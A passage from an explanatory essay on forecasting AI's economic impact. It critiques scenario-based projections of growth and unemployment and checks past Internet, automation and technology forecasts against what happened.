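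A detailed extreme scenario lets people debate what to do if it happens. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at the level expected without AI would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare together, and that governments have never compensated people for technological change on that scale. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is, because much of the shift would happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, so fewer workers would need to change occupation. Tabarrok also notes that US unemployment benefits rose to about 2.5% of GDP in 2020. The retirement argument is stronger, since the 2020 benefits were less than a third of what the extreme scenario would require. However, Tabarrok concedes that retirement would make little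 difference by 2030.

### What the three scenarios leave out

The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out robots, which the authors don't think they can ignore beyond then. The results therefore cover only about the first three of the fifteen years to 2041. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, lists other omissions, including recessions, catastrophes caused by AI and opposition to data centres. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, which could put others out of work.

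The three scenarios also cover fewer combinations of conditions than they seem to. The most capable AI always comes with the fewest new tasks and the hardest job searches, although an economy could have one without the others. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the AI of the substantial scenario with the labour-market settings of the extreme one, and make capital slower to expand. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Fully compensating cognitive workers for their lost income would take 84% of the gains from AI. Workers as a whole do worse here than in any of the three named scenarios, even though AI is far less capable than in the extreme one.

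The supply of capital matters nearly as much as AI's abilities. Depending on how easily the economy can add capital, AI in the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% to 43% and leaves average wages between 9% lower and 30% higher than they would be without it. The scenarios assume that capital responds at a rate near the middle of the range tested, but nobody has measured this rate for an investment boom like this one.

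Anthropic sells AI, so it could benefit if readers believed that AI is about to transform the economy. The starting estimate of how much work AI affects also comes from data on its own AI model, Claude. On the other hand, anyone can change the settings in an online version of the economic model, as Tabarrok did when extending it to ten years. Acemoglu, Moll and Benjamin Jones all commented on a draft, though Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that disruption will be as fast or as large as the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast.

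### Futures without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues write of their scenarios that "we attach no probabilities to them", so nobody can score them. If growth in 2029 is 3.5%, it will fall between the modest and substantial scenarios, and neither will have been wrong. Even growth of 1% would not count against Korinek and colleagues, who never said it was unlikely. MacAskill and Moll's bet is much narrower, but it can be scored, because one side will have lost money by the end of 2033.

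Leaving out probabilities can also make remote outcomes look as likely as ordinary ones. Readers who see three equal columns may take the middle one as the forecast, but its 5.4% growth is three times what CBO projects and above even Moll and Imas's 4 to 5%. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page for general readers, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

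Scenarios are even harder to weigh against each other when they come from different sources. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five published futures for world GDP per person to 2050, including modest growth, an intelligence explosion and human extinction. The chart shows how widely the published scenarios differ, but a reader can't tell from it which ones deserve the most attention.

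Calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of how likely it is, so planners who use scenarios still rely on probabilities. Governments have limited money, and preparing for one future leaves less for the others. Suppose a system for paying income support to millions of unemployed office workers costs $10 billion to set up and would prevent $500 billion of losses in the extreme scenario. It is worth building if the chance of that scenario is above 2%. The best argument for scenario planning is that the government doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 30%. But it still has to judge whether the chance is above 2%.

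The other defence of leaving out probabilities is that the outcome depends on what people do. McCrory told Brown that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". That is true, but it is a reason to forecast what would happen under each policy, not to avoid forecasting. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend combining scenarios with conditional forecasts, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular decision would change it.

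### Adding probabilities to the scenarios

A probability has to apply to a range, because the chance that growth will be exactly 5.4% is close to zero. The scenarios could become forecasts if each stood for a range of outcomes, such as growth in 2029 below 3%, between 3% and 10%, or above 10%. People could then give each range a probability and score the forecasts in 2030.

Suppose someone gives the modest scenario a 60% chance, the substantial one 30% and the extreme one 10%. The average effect is then 6.7% more GDP, and average unemployment is 4.9%. No government would do much to prepare for 4.9% unemployment, although this person thinks there is a one in ten chance of nearly 12%. As advocates of scenarios say, a single number hides that risk. But the extreme scenario also supplies almost half of the 6.7%. If its chance were 2% instead of 10%, with the difference going to the modest scenario,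 the average would fall to 4.2%. The paper leaves out these probabilities, which matter as much as anything in its model.

Karger and colleagues' survey combines scenarios with forecasts, because it also asked people how likely each scenario was. Korinek and colleagues' survey of US adults doesn't provide such probabilities. It asked what people expect from AI, and the share of people who expect an outcome is not the probability that it will happen.

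Economists can also test Korinek and colleagues' model without assigning probabilities to its scenarios, because each scenario is a conditional forecast. In 2030 they could measure how much work AI does and how much time it saves, enter those figures in the model, and compare the growth and unemployment it predicts with the actual figures. Fixing the model's settings for capital and wages in advance would prevent anyone from adjusting them afterward to make the results fit.

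Planners can use measurements in a similar way before 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. If AI reached one, planners would revise any plan that assumes slow progress. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing. In the model, the three scenarios barely differ until after 2027.

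## What forecasters said about the Internet economy, and what happened

Forecasts about the Internet from the 1990s can now be checked against what happened, unlike fifteen-year forecasts of AI. Some were about use, such as how many people would go online or shop online, and others were about economic effects, usually on productivity growth. Several forecasters were badly wrong about one kind and close to right about the other.

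### How many people would use it

On 27 February 1995, Newsweek published a column headlined "The Internet? Bah!", as The 1995 Blog (2015) recounts. Its writer, Clifford Stoll, was a scientist who had been online for two decades. He mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the Internet, writing "Uh, sure." Amazon opened as an online bookshop that July. According to Quartz, which scored 25 technology forecasts from the mid-1990s, Stoll argued that shoppers needed to handle goods, that nobody had a reliable way to pay online, and that buying depended on personal contact. Fraud and mistrust did trouble the early online shops, but Stoll was wrong to treat these problems as permanent, because companies could make a lot of money by solving them. He later called the column a "howler".

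In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman, then at MIT, predicted that the Internet's growth would "slow drastically". His article in the technology magazine Red Herring, *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, disputed Metcalfe's law, which says that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other". He was right about most pairs, but people join a network for the few connections they want.

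By Quartz's figures, the Internet had about 14 million users in 1993, 361 million in 2000, nearly two billion in 2010 and more than five billion by the mid-2020s. Annual percentage growth did slow, from about 59% before 2000 to about 19% in the following decade, as happens with any technology that starts near zero and spreads through a limited population. But the number of new users each year more than tripled, from about 50 million to about 160 million, so Krugman was wrong in the sense he intended.

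A more careful forecast of use came from Joseph Bailey of the University of Maryland. In 2000 he took part in a project on the Internet at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Bailey put online sales at about 1% of US retail sales and thought they were unlikely to pass 10% in the foreseeable future, as Rivlin and Litan (2001) report in *The Economy and the Internet*. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) gives the official series:

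| Quarter | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 0.8% |
| Last quarter of 2005 | 2.6% |
| Last quarter of 2015 | 7.4% |
| First quarter of 2019 | 10.0% |
| First quarter of 2020 | 11.9% |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 16.3% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 14.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16.9% |

Online shopping's share of US retail sales reached 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), and nearly 18% in the third, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Bailey's 10% ceiling held for 19 years, so a fifteen-year forecast would have been right, even though the share passed 10% four years after the forecast period ended.

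### The fax machine and five other predictions

In his most famous line, Krugman wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the Internet's impact on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". It was one of six predictions in a box at the end of the article.

| Prediction of June 1998 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth will drop sharply in 1998, because 1997 was a blip | Wrong. Growth averaged about 3% a year until 2004 |
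| Inflation will probably exceed 3% in 1999 | Wrong. Consumer prices rose by 2.2% |
| America's belief that it has pulled ahead of other countries will evaporate in two or three years | Too vague to score |
| The Internet's growth will slow drastically, and its economic impact will match the fax machine's | Wrong on growth; disputed on impact |
| The number of IT jobs will start to fall, and within ten years "information economy" will sound silly | Wrong |
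| A shortage of raw materials like that of the 1970s will come within 20 years | Partly right. Oil and food prices rose steeply in 2007 and 2008 |

Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* judges the first five predictions wrong but accepts that the sixth came true for a time. Krugman also estimated in passing that underlying American productivity growth was 1.5% a year or less. That was about half the actual rate for the next six years, but almost exactly right for the fifteen years after 2004.

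### The new economy

Optimists in the late 1990s believed that information technology had created a "new economy" that was both faster-growing and more stable. One of the most ambitious forecasts was *The Long Boom*, a 1997 Wired article that Peter Schwartz, Peter Leyden and Joel Hyatt expanded into a book with a vision of the world in 2020. According to the article, growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years, which means about 6% a year. World output grew by 3 to 3.5% a year, depending on how one converts currencies, so doubling took 20 years or more. Much of that growth came from China and India catching up with richer countries, often by using much older technology.

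Another optimist, the economist Rudi Dornbusch, argued in the Wall Street Journal in 1998 that the boom could go on forever, according to BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet*. The United States went into recession in March 2001.

New technology was supposed to make the economy more stable by helping firms avoid a buildup of unsold goods. In an ordinary slump, sales fall, unsold goods pile up, and firms cut production hard to clear them. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in early 2001 that new technology let firms see such imbalances "virtually in real time" and cut production at once. Krugman quoted this in *Chip of Fools* (2001), a New York Times column published less than two months later. By then American firms had been slow to cut production and had huge stocks of unsold goods. Cisco, which made much of the equipment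 the Internet ran on and managed its own suppliers online, had written off $2.5 billion of inventory.

Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. BloombergQuint reports that he expected the economy's ups and downs to become more extreme but much shorter. The next recession, which began at the end of 2007, lasted eighteen months, longer than any since the 1930s, and the recovery was slow.

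The economists Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers made the most carefully argued optimistic case at a Federal Reserve conference in 2001. They expected the technology sector to keep growing faster than the rest of the economy, because each fall in the price of computing would lead people to buy so much more that total spending on it rose. Alice Rivlin, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, shared their optimism in her response, *The “New Economy”*, but called their forecast "essentially a hunch and a hope". She said it might fail if households already had all the computing power they cared to learn to use and firms were held back by their own organisation instead of a lack of equipment. The sector would then stay healthy but stop outgrowing the rest of the economy.

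That is closer to what happened, at least for computers. Jones and Tonetti note that computers' share of national income has fallen since 2000. DeLong and Summers were therefore broadly right about the pace of technical progress but wrong about how buyers would respond.

### The Brookings estimates

Rivlin and Robert Litan ran the Brookings project that included Bailey's work. They asked specialists in eight parts of the economy, from trucking to higher education, to study the firms furthest ahead in using the Internet. The specialists then estimated how productivity would change over about five years if the rest of each industry followed. Acemoglu's forecast for AI uses a similar extrapolation.

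Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School started his forecast for manufacturing with Cisco's estimate that the Internet had cut its costs by more than 5%. He assumed that other manufacturers would save much less, 1 to 2% over five years. That would add 0.2 to 0.4% a year to manufacturing productivity, and the savings would eventually reach $50 billion to $100 billion. Charles Fine and Daniel Raff expected a larger but one-time gain for car makers, about 11% of costs.

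Some of the most striking estimates were for health care. Processing a paper insurance claim cost $10 to $15, compared with a claimed $2 to $4 through the existing electronic system, and web-based firms thought they could do it for 2 to 4 cents. Moving all claims to the web might save $20 billion a year. Rivlin and Litan thought annual savings across the whole economy could easily exceed $200 billion, about 2% of GDP at the time. Rivlin used the sector estimates to guess that the Internet would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for five years.

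Cisco looks like a poor choice of model for manufacturing after its write-off in 2001. Cisco, which sold Internet equipment, had also estimated the savings itself. It probably did save money on ordering and invoicing, but, as Krugman suggested, outsourcing most of its production may also have left it with less control when demand fell. An estimate from a leading firm in a good year leaves out that kind of drawback. Forecasters who now extrapolate from the firms that use AI best face the same problem.

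Rivlin and Litan expected the largest benefits from the Internet in "old economy" sectors such as health care and government. Health care was about 14% of GDP when they wrote and is about 18% now. The share might have risen more without the Internet, but any savings are hard to see in total health spending. Fine and Raff expected far fewer car dealers and salesmen. Most Americans still buy new cars from a dealer, partly because many states restrict manufacturers from selling directly.

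The project's critics doubted that the gains would be large. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University ranked the Internet only thirteenth among the major innovations of the previous century. He also thought the benefits of information technology had stayed largely within the industry that produced it. Rivlin and Litan acknowledged the further difficulty that nobody could know how productive firms would have been without the Internet.

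For that reason nobody can properly judge the estimated gain of 0.25 to 0.5 points. Productivity growth stayed high until 2004, which is consistent with the estimate but also with no gain. Still, the forecast of a temporary gain of a few tenths of a point was far closer to what happened over the next twenty years than the forecast of 6% growth in the world economy.

### The official projections of 2001

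In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office and the White House's Office of Management and Budget both projected that productivity growth would slow to an average of about 2% by 2010, according to Rivlin and Litan. Optimists replied that the same forecasters had missed the boom that began in 1995, which almost no one inside or outside government had foreseen. Rivlin told a 2001 conference that economists had "abysmal track records" in predicting changes in productivity growth, since they had also missed the slowdown after 1973.

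The table combines Rivlin and Litan's figures for the earlier periods with later official data.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| Late 1940s to 1973 | About 2.5 |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.4 |
| 1995 to 2004 | About 3 |
| 2005 to 2019 | About 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |

The last figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which also gives 2.1% as the average since 1947. Gordon, who still thinks the great inventions have already been made, has an open bet that productivity will grow slowly in the 2020s.

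Official forecasters correctly predicted that growth would slow, but their forecast of about 2% a year for 2001 to 2010 was about half a point too low. Growth averaged roughly 2.5% a year over that period. Over the fifteen years from 2001 to 2015, it averaged roughly 2%, almost exactly the rate they had forecast. This match was the result of two errors that cancelled out, since they had not foreseen that growth would stay high for four years and then fall well below 2%.

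A forecast that ignored the Internet would have been just as accurate. Output per hour also grew about 2.1% a year on average from the late 1940s to 2001. Extending the boom's 3% growth for fifteen years would have predicted a 56% rise in output per hour by 2015, but the actual rise was about 35%.

### How much came from information technology

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much each source contributes to productivity growth. They multiply the growth in each kind of equipment per worker by the share of national income it earns. If computers and software earn 5% of income and the amount per worker grows by 20% a year, they add one percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. This assumes that firms pay about what the equipment is worth to them. Economists then add the productivity gains in the industries that make the equipment, such as better chips from the same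 factory.

In 2008 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh applied this method to the American private economy. They estimated that labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 to 2.7% from 1995 to 2000. Information technology accounted for 0.94 points of the increase, or more than three quarters. From 2000 to 2006 productivity grew nearly as fast, at 2.5% a year, but information technology's contribution fell from about 1.6 points to just under one.

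John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, later studied why the boom ended. He found that productivity growth slowed before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't have started the slowdown. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily, and he concluded that growth had returned to normal after an exceptional decade. In other words, information technology had raised the level of output but had not permanently raised its growth rate.

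This evidence does not isolate the Internet's effect, because growth accounting groups computers, software and communications equipment together. The boom also started in 1995, when hardly any business took place online. Even in 2001, Rivlin and Litan thought online commerce was still too small to have had much effect on productivity. The boom shows that the sceptics were wrong about computers, but it is weaker evidence that they were wrong about the Internet.

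### Krugman's defence

Krugman has assessed his own record several times, with different verdicts. In *Chip of Fools* he wrote that for the previous few years the joke had been on sceptics like himself. In a 2014 interview quoted by Econlib, he said he had "greatly underestimated" the economic impact of information technology. He told Snopes that he could not remember writing the Red Herring article, had been trying to be provocative, and "got it wrong".

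In 2023 Krugman offered a partial defence. He conceded that the Internet had not petered out, but argued that "by the numbers" the sceptics had won. He compared growth in labour productivity and total factor productivity over successive 25-year periods, and found no great boom after the Internet's arrival. He repeats the point in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), which describes the boom as ending disappointingly early.

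The numbers support him against the people who expected a permanent boom. One reason the measured effect was small is that much of what happened online replaced something that had happened offline. Skanda Amarnath of Employ America, a research and advocacy group, makes this argument in BloombergQuint's article, with shopping and advertising as his examples. Hulten's theorem suggests how little such a shift adds. Retailing is about 6% of the American economy, and about 18% of sales are now online. If selling online costs a third less, which is an invented figure, the gain is

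0.06 × 0.18 × 0.33 = 0.0036, or about 0.4%

On these assumptions, online shopping added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth over a quarter of a century, even though it changed high streets and made Amazon one of the world's largest companies.

Krugman's defence works less well for the sentence he wrote, which named 2005, when the ten-year growth rate of productivity was near its highest level in decades. A comparison over 25 years mixes that boom with the weak years after it. It also measures total growth, so the Internet could have added a good deal while something else slowed the economy. Charles Jones's argument that growth needs a steady supply of great inventions just to stay at 2% would fit that pattern. Krugman mentions possible offsetting factors but treats them as an excuse. The objection is reasonable, but it can be used to defend almost any failed forecast, and it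 needs evidence of what the other factor was.

Nobody ever measured the fax machine's effect either, though Krugman wrote in 2001 that it seemed to do little or nothing for overall productivity. His forecast that the Internet's effect would be "no greater than the fax machine's" is defensible if it means too small to see clearly in the national statistics. If it means zero, it is very probably wrong, because even small savings on ordering, invoicing and searching add up across a whole economy.

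### Benefits that GDP misses

The main argument against Krugman's defence is that GDP measures the wrong thing. A free website adds to GDP mostly through its advertising, however much people value it. Rivlin warned in 2001 that many of the Internet's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and greater convenience, might never appear in GDP. The economist David Henderson, who now writes for Econlib, had argued in 1997 that the official data were missing what computers had done for banking and office work.

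In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado writes that the smartphone era was, measured by productivity, the most stagnant period in the United States in a century, but that he can't imagine doing his job without Google and Wikipedia. He sides with the data, because their purpose is to stop people from being fooled by their own impressions.

Krugman replies that GDP has always missed many benefits. It did not count the fall in infant deaths that followed better sanitation, or the cleaner air after 1970. About one American household in five had a washing machine in 1920, and nearly all had one or could use one by 1970. He doubts that the spread of washing machines mattered less than broadband. Uncounted benefits can explain the slowdown only if they started to grow faster around 2004.

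The gap that digital services would have to fill is large. If output per hour had grown by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 instead of 1.5%, American output in 2015 would have been about 17% higher, or roughly $3 trillion, which is close to $10,000 a person. Chad Syverson, one of the economists who proposed the productivity J-curve, made a similar calculation in 2017 and found that existing estimates of the value of digital services fell far short of the gap. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used information technology heavily.

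Later surveys produced much larger values. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published experiments in which they asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for e-mail and $3,648 for online maps. On these figures, search alone would fill Syverson's gap. But people would also demand very large sums to give up electricity or running water, and GDP leaves out most of that value too. Search engines and e-mail were already widespread during the boom, so they don't explain why measured growth fell afterwards.

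Free services have therefore made people better off than GDP suggests, probably by a lot, but they explain little of the slowdown. The forecasters who predicted faster productivity growth were making a claim about official statistics, so benefits outside those statistics don't make their forecasts right.

### Errors of direction, size, timing and measurement

| Forecast | Subject | Main error |
|---|---|---|
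| Stoll, 1995: people won't shop or read the news online | Use | Direction |
| Krugman, 1998: the Internet's growth will slow drastically | Use | Direction |
| Bailey, 2000: online retail is unlikely to pass 10% | Use | Timing: right until 2019 |
| *The Long Boom*, 1997: growth could reach about 6% a year | Effect | Size: nearly twice the actual rate |
| Dornbusch, 1998: the boom could last forever | Effect | Direction |
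| Krugman, 1998: underlying productivity growth is 1.5% or less | Effect | Timing: six years too early |
| Krugman, 1998: no more impact than the fax machine | Effect | Measurement: depends on what one counts |
| Litan and Rivlin, 2001: 0.25 to 0.5 points a year for five years | Effect | None established, because nobody measures the Internet's share |
| Official projections, 2001: productivity growth of about 2% | Effect | Timing: right on average over fifteen years, wrong about the path |

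Pessimists, who assumed that the Internet's early faults would last, made the worst errors about its use. Optimists correctly predicted that nearly everyone would go online, but they were the most wrong about the economic effect because they concluded that the economy would change as much as daily life did. A correct prediction of what AI can do, or of how many people will use it, is therefore weak evidence about its effect on growth.

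Even the accuracy of a productivity forecast depends on its starting date. A 1995 forecast that information technology would raise productivity growth over the next fifteen years would have been right, because growth averaged a little over 2.5% a year, up from 1.4% in the previous two decades. The same forecast made at the end of 2004 would have been wrong, because growth over the following fifteen years was about 1.5%, half the rate of the boom, even though billions more people had gone online.

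## How well other long-range technology forecasts did

The best-known forecasts about the Internet are a poor sample, because people remember the ones that now look silly. Lists of bad predictions have the same bias. The science fiction writer Gregory Benford and the editors of Popular Mechanics collected the magazine's predictions from 1902 to 1969 under the title *The Future That Never Was*. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, points out that some of them failed spectacularly and others succeeded just as spectacularly. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about forecasting ten or more years ahead, whether for or against it, rest on anecdotes chosen to suit one side.

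A fairer test is to gather forecasts without regard to how they turned out and score all of them. Researchers who did this mostly found that fewer than half came true. Forecasts of inventions also did better than forecasts of their effects on the economy or society, the kind people now make about AI and growth.

### How many came true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. It covered 1,556 predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

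Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. So a forecast that AI will change little is not automatically safer, although economic growth has been much steadier than most technologies. Experts on a particular subject did no better than anyone else, and general technical knowledge helped only slightly, if at all. Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods, interprets the same results as showing that people with experience in the relevant field had a slight advantage.

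The most closely studied list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 was best and 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as right.

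The judges often disagreed, mainly about vague items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, but the total still seems fairly reliable. The futurist Andy Hines also scored the same list and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no more than about 50% were right in any other field. The judges gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The economist John Kay adds that personal flying platforms, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities never came either.

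Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its trends were already visible in 1967. Computers were getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and revenue from each improvement funded the next. Hibernation had no such trend. AI has trends similar to computing's, so forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do probably deserve more trust than most technology forecasts.

Someone who knew in 1967 how good computers would become would probably have predicted faster growth. That prediction would have been wrong for most of the rest of the century, because productivity grew more slowly from 1973 to 1995.

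### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find responsible people who would argue that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen.

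The sentence could also mean that they considered 90 to 95 of the innovations likely, with "likely" meaning a probability of about 65% or more. Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, the items on the first list must all have been above 83%.

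Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so Muehlhauser's case isn't conclusive. But that disclaimer is hard to reconcile with a list titled "very likely". Such confidence would do badly on the Brier score, a measure of forecast error where lower is better. With 45 of the 100 items happening, a forecaster who gave each item a 92% chance would score 0.47, while one who knew nothing and gave each a 50% chance would score 0.25.

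### A test of 435 forecasts

Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a larger study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The researchers could check 435 of the forecasts, and about 35% of those succeeded. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2041 would still succeed if the event happened 4.5 years early or late.

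Economic forecasts did worst, with 18% succeeding, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. The gap is too large to be chance, but it has causes other than the difficulty of economics. Near misses counted as failures, so a forecast of 3.5% annual growth could fail if actual growth was 3.2%, even though most planners would call that forecast good. More than half of the economic forecasts also came from scenario exercises, whose writers often don't intend the scenarios as predictions.

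Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those based on models, 30% for scenarios, and 16% for expert opinion. The expert forecasts all came from a single 1964 report by the RAND researchers Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, so their low success rate may reflect that report's faults more than those of experts in general. For example, Gordon and Helmer's report included a forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had already introduced one, the bazooka, in 1942.

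Both sides of the argument about AI extrapolate from trends, so the trend result doesn't settle it. Economists who expect growth of about 2% extrapolate from past GDP, and people who expect explosive growth extrapolate from past computing power and AI capability.

Mullins compares these rates with random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time. This figure assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A 15-year forecast has a window about ten years wide, so a guess succeeds with probability 10/59, or 17%. Averaging over all forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years gives 21%. The 59 years come from the longest forecast and the largest error in the data, and assuming 100 years instead would give an average of 12%. Muehlhauser doesn't find this baseline convincing.

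Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but tested only whether any was significantly worse. Trends, models and scenarios clearly did better than the 21% expected from guessing, but expert opinion did not, scoring 17% after Mullins removed some extreme cases.

The study's most surprising result is that forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as forecasts for ten years. This is probably a product of the scoring, because a longer forecast gets a wider window. Mullins's own formula shows how much the wider window helps:

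| Length of forecast | Succeeded | A random guess would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 34% | 17% (at 15 years) |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 30% (at 28 years) |

The ten-year forecasts were nearly three times as good as guessing, but the longest ones were barely better than guessing. An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), also found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate.

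Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late, but this covers only the 236 forecasts whose events happened. Nearly all the other predicted events have yet to happen, so on the whole the forecasters expected too much too soon.

### Forecasts of work lost to computers

Many Americans in the 1960s expected automation to transform work within a generation. Time magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the country would in effect be independently wealthy. The dean of Washington Cathedral said that automation worried him more than nuclear war, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Later forecasters based their predictions on calculations instead of impressions like these.

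In the mid-1980s, the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin published one of the most detailed long-range technology forecasts. They used input-output analysis, for which Leontief had won a Nobel Prize. The method starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry, and how many workers of each kind it needs, to produce one unit of output. Leontief and Duchin changed the entries to reflect the spread of computers, robots and office machines, then calculated how many workers the United States would need in 2000 to produce the goods and services that government forecasters expected people to want.

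In Leontief and Duchin's fastest scenario, the economy would need over 20 million fewer workers in 2000 than it would with 1980 technology, a reduction of about 12%. Clerical workers would fall from 17.8% of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000. The 20 million figure is the labour saved in producing a fixed amount of output, not a forecast of unemployment. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy could move smoothly to the new technology.

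Leontief and Duchin were right about unemployment, which was 4% in 2000, the lowest in thirty years. They were partly right about office work. In the government's household survey, clerical workers' share of employment fell from 16.3% in 1983 to 13.8% in 2000, about half as fast as they had projected. The number of secretaries dropped by about a third, but the total number of clerical jobs rose by more than two million.

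Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, had already identified the main weakness, which was that Leontief and Duchin assumed a revolution in office work but no change in what people bought. If computers make insurance cheaper to process, insurers can charge less and sell more of it. An insurer that needs 30% less clerical time for each policy but sells 43% more policies needs as many clerks as before. Cheaper office work can also make new products possible, such as credit cards for people whom banks once found too costly to serve.

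Hunt and Hunt supported this with data from 1972 to 1982, when the United States gained about four million clerical jobs. About three million came from general economic growth and 600,000 from the expansion of industries that employ many clerks. Even in finance, where clerks were becoming a smaller share of staff, those two sources added more than six times as many clerical jobs as that shift removed.

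Hunt and Hunt's own forecast was too optimistic in the long run. They found it hard to believe that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than other jobs over the next decade, but from 1983 to 2000 clerical jobs grew by 14% while all jobs grew by 34%. The best forecast of the period may be the one in the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984). The office expected automation to reduce manufacturing jobs but saw no reason why it had to cause significant national unemployment in that decade or the next. Between 1980 and 2018 employment in the industries that produce goods fell by 0.4% a year, while total employment grew by 1.4% a year, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York State.

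Leontief also expected a much shorter working week, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) describes. The blog attributes this idea to an unstated assumption that output will soon be enough to satisfy everyone, so people will choose to work less. John Maynard Keynes made the same mistake in 1930, when he wrote that his generation's grandchildren might work 15 hours a week. Americans worked about 1,800 hours a year in 1980 and work about as many now. Keynes's growth forecast was accurate, however. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and American income per person is now about seven times its 1930 level.

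### The 47% estimate

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American workers were in jobs at high risk of computerisation. They and other machine learning researchers first judged whether computers could do all of the work in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then trained a program to predict those judgments from nine features of a job, including how much originality, persuasion and manual dexterity it needs. The program gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation, and they counted anything above 70% as high risk.

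Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could technically be automated over an unspecified period, which they thought might be a decade or two. They said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate, which would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. They also left out any new jobs that technology might create. Many newspapers nevertheless reported that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within twenty years.

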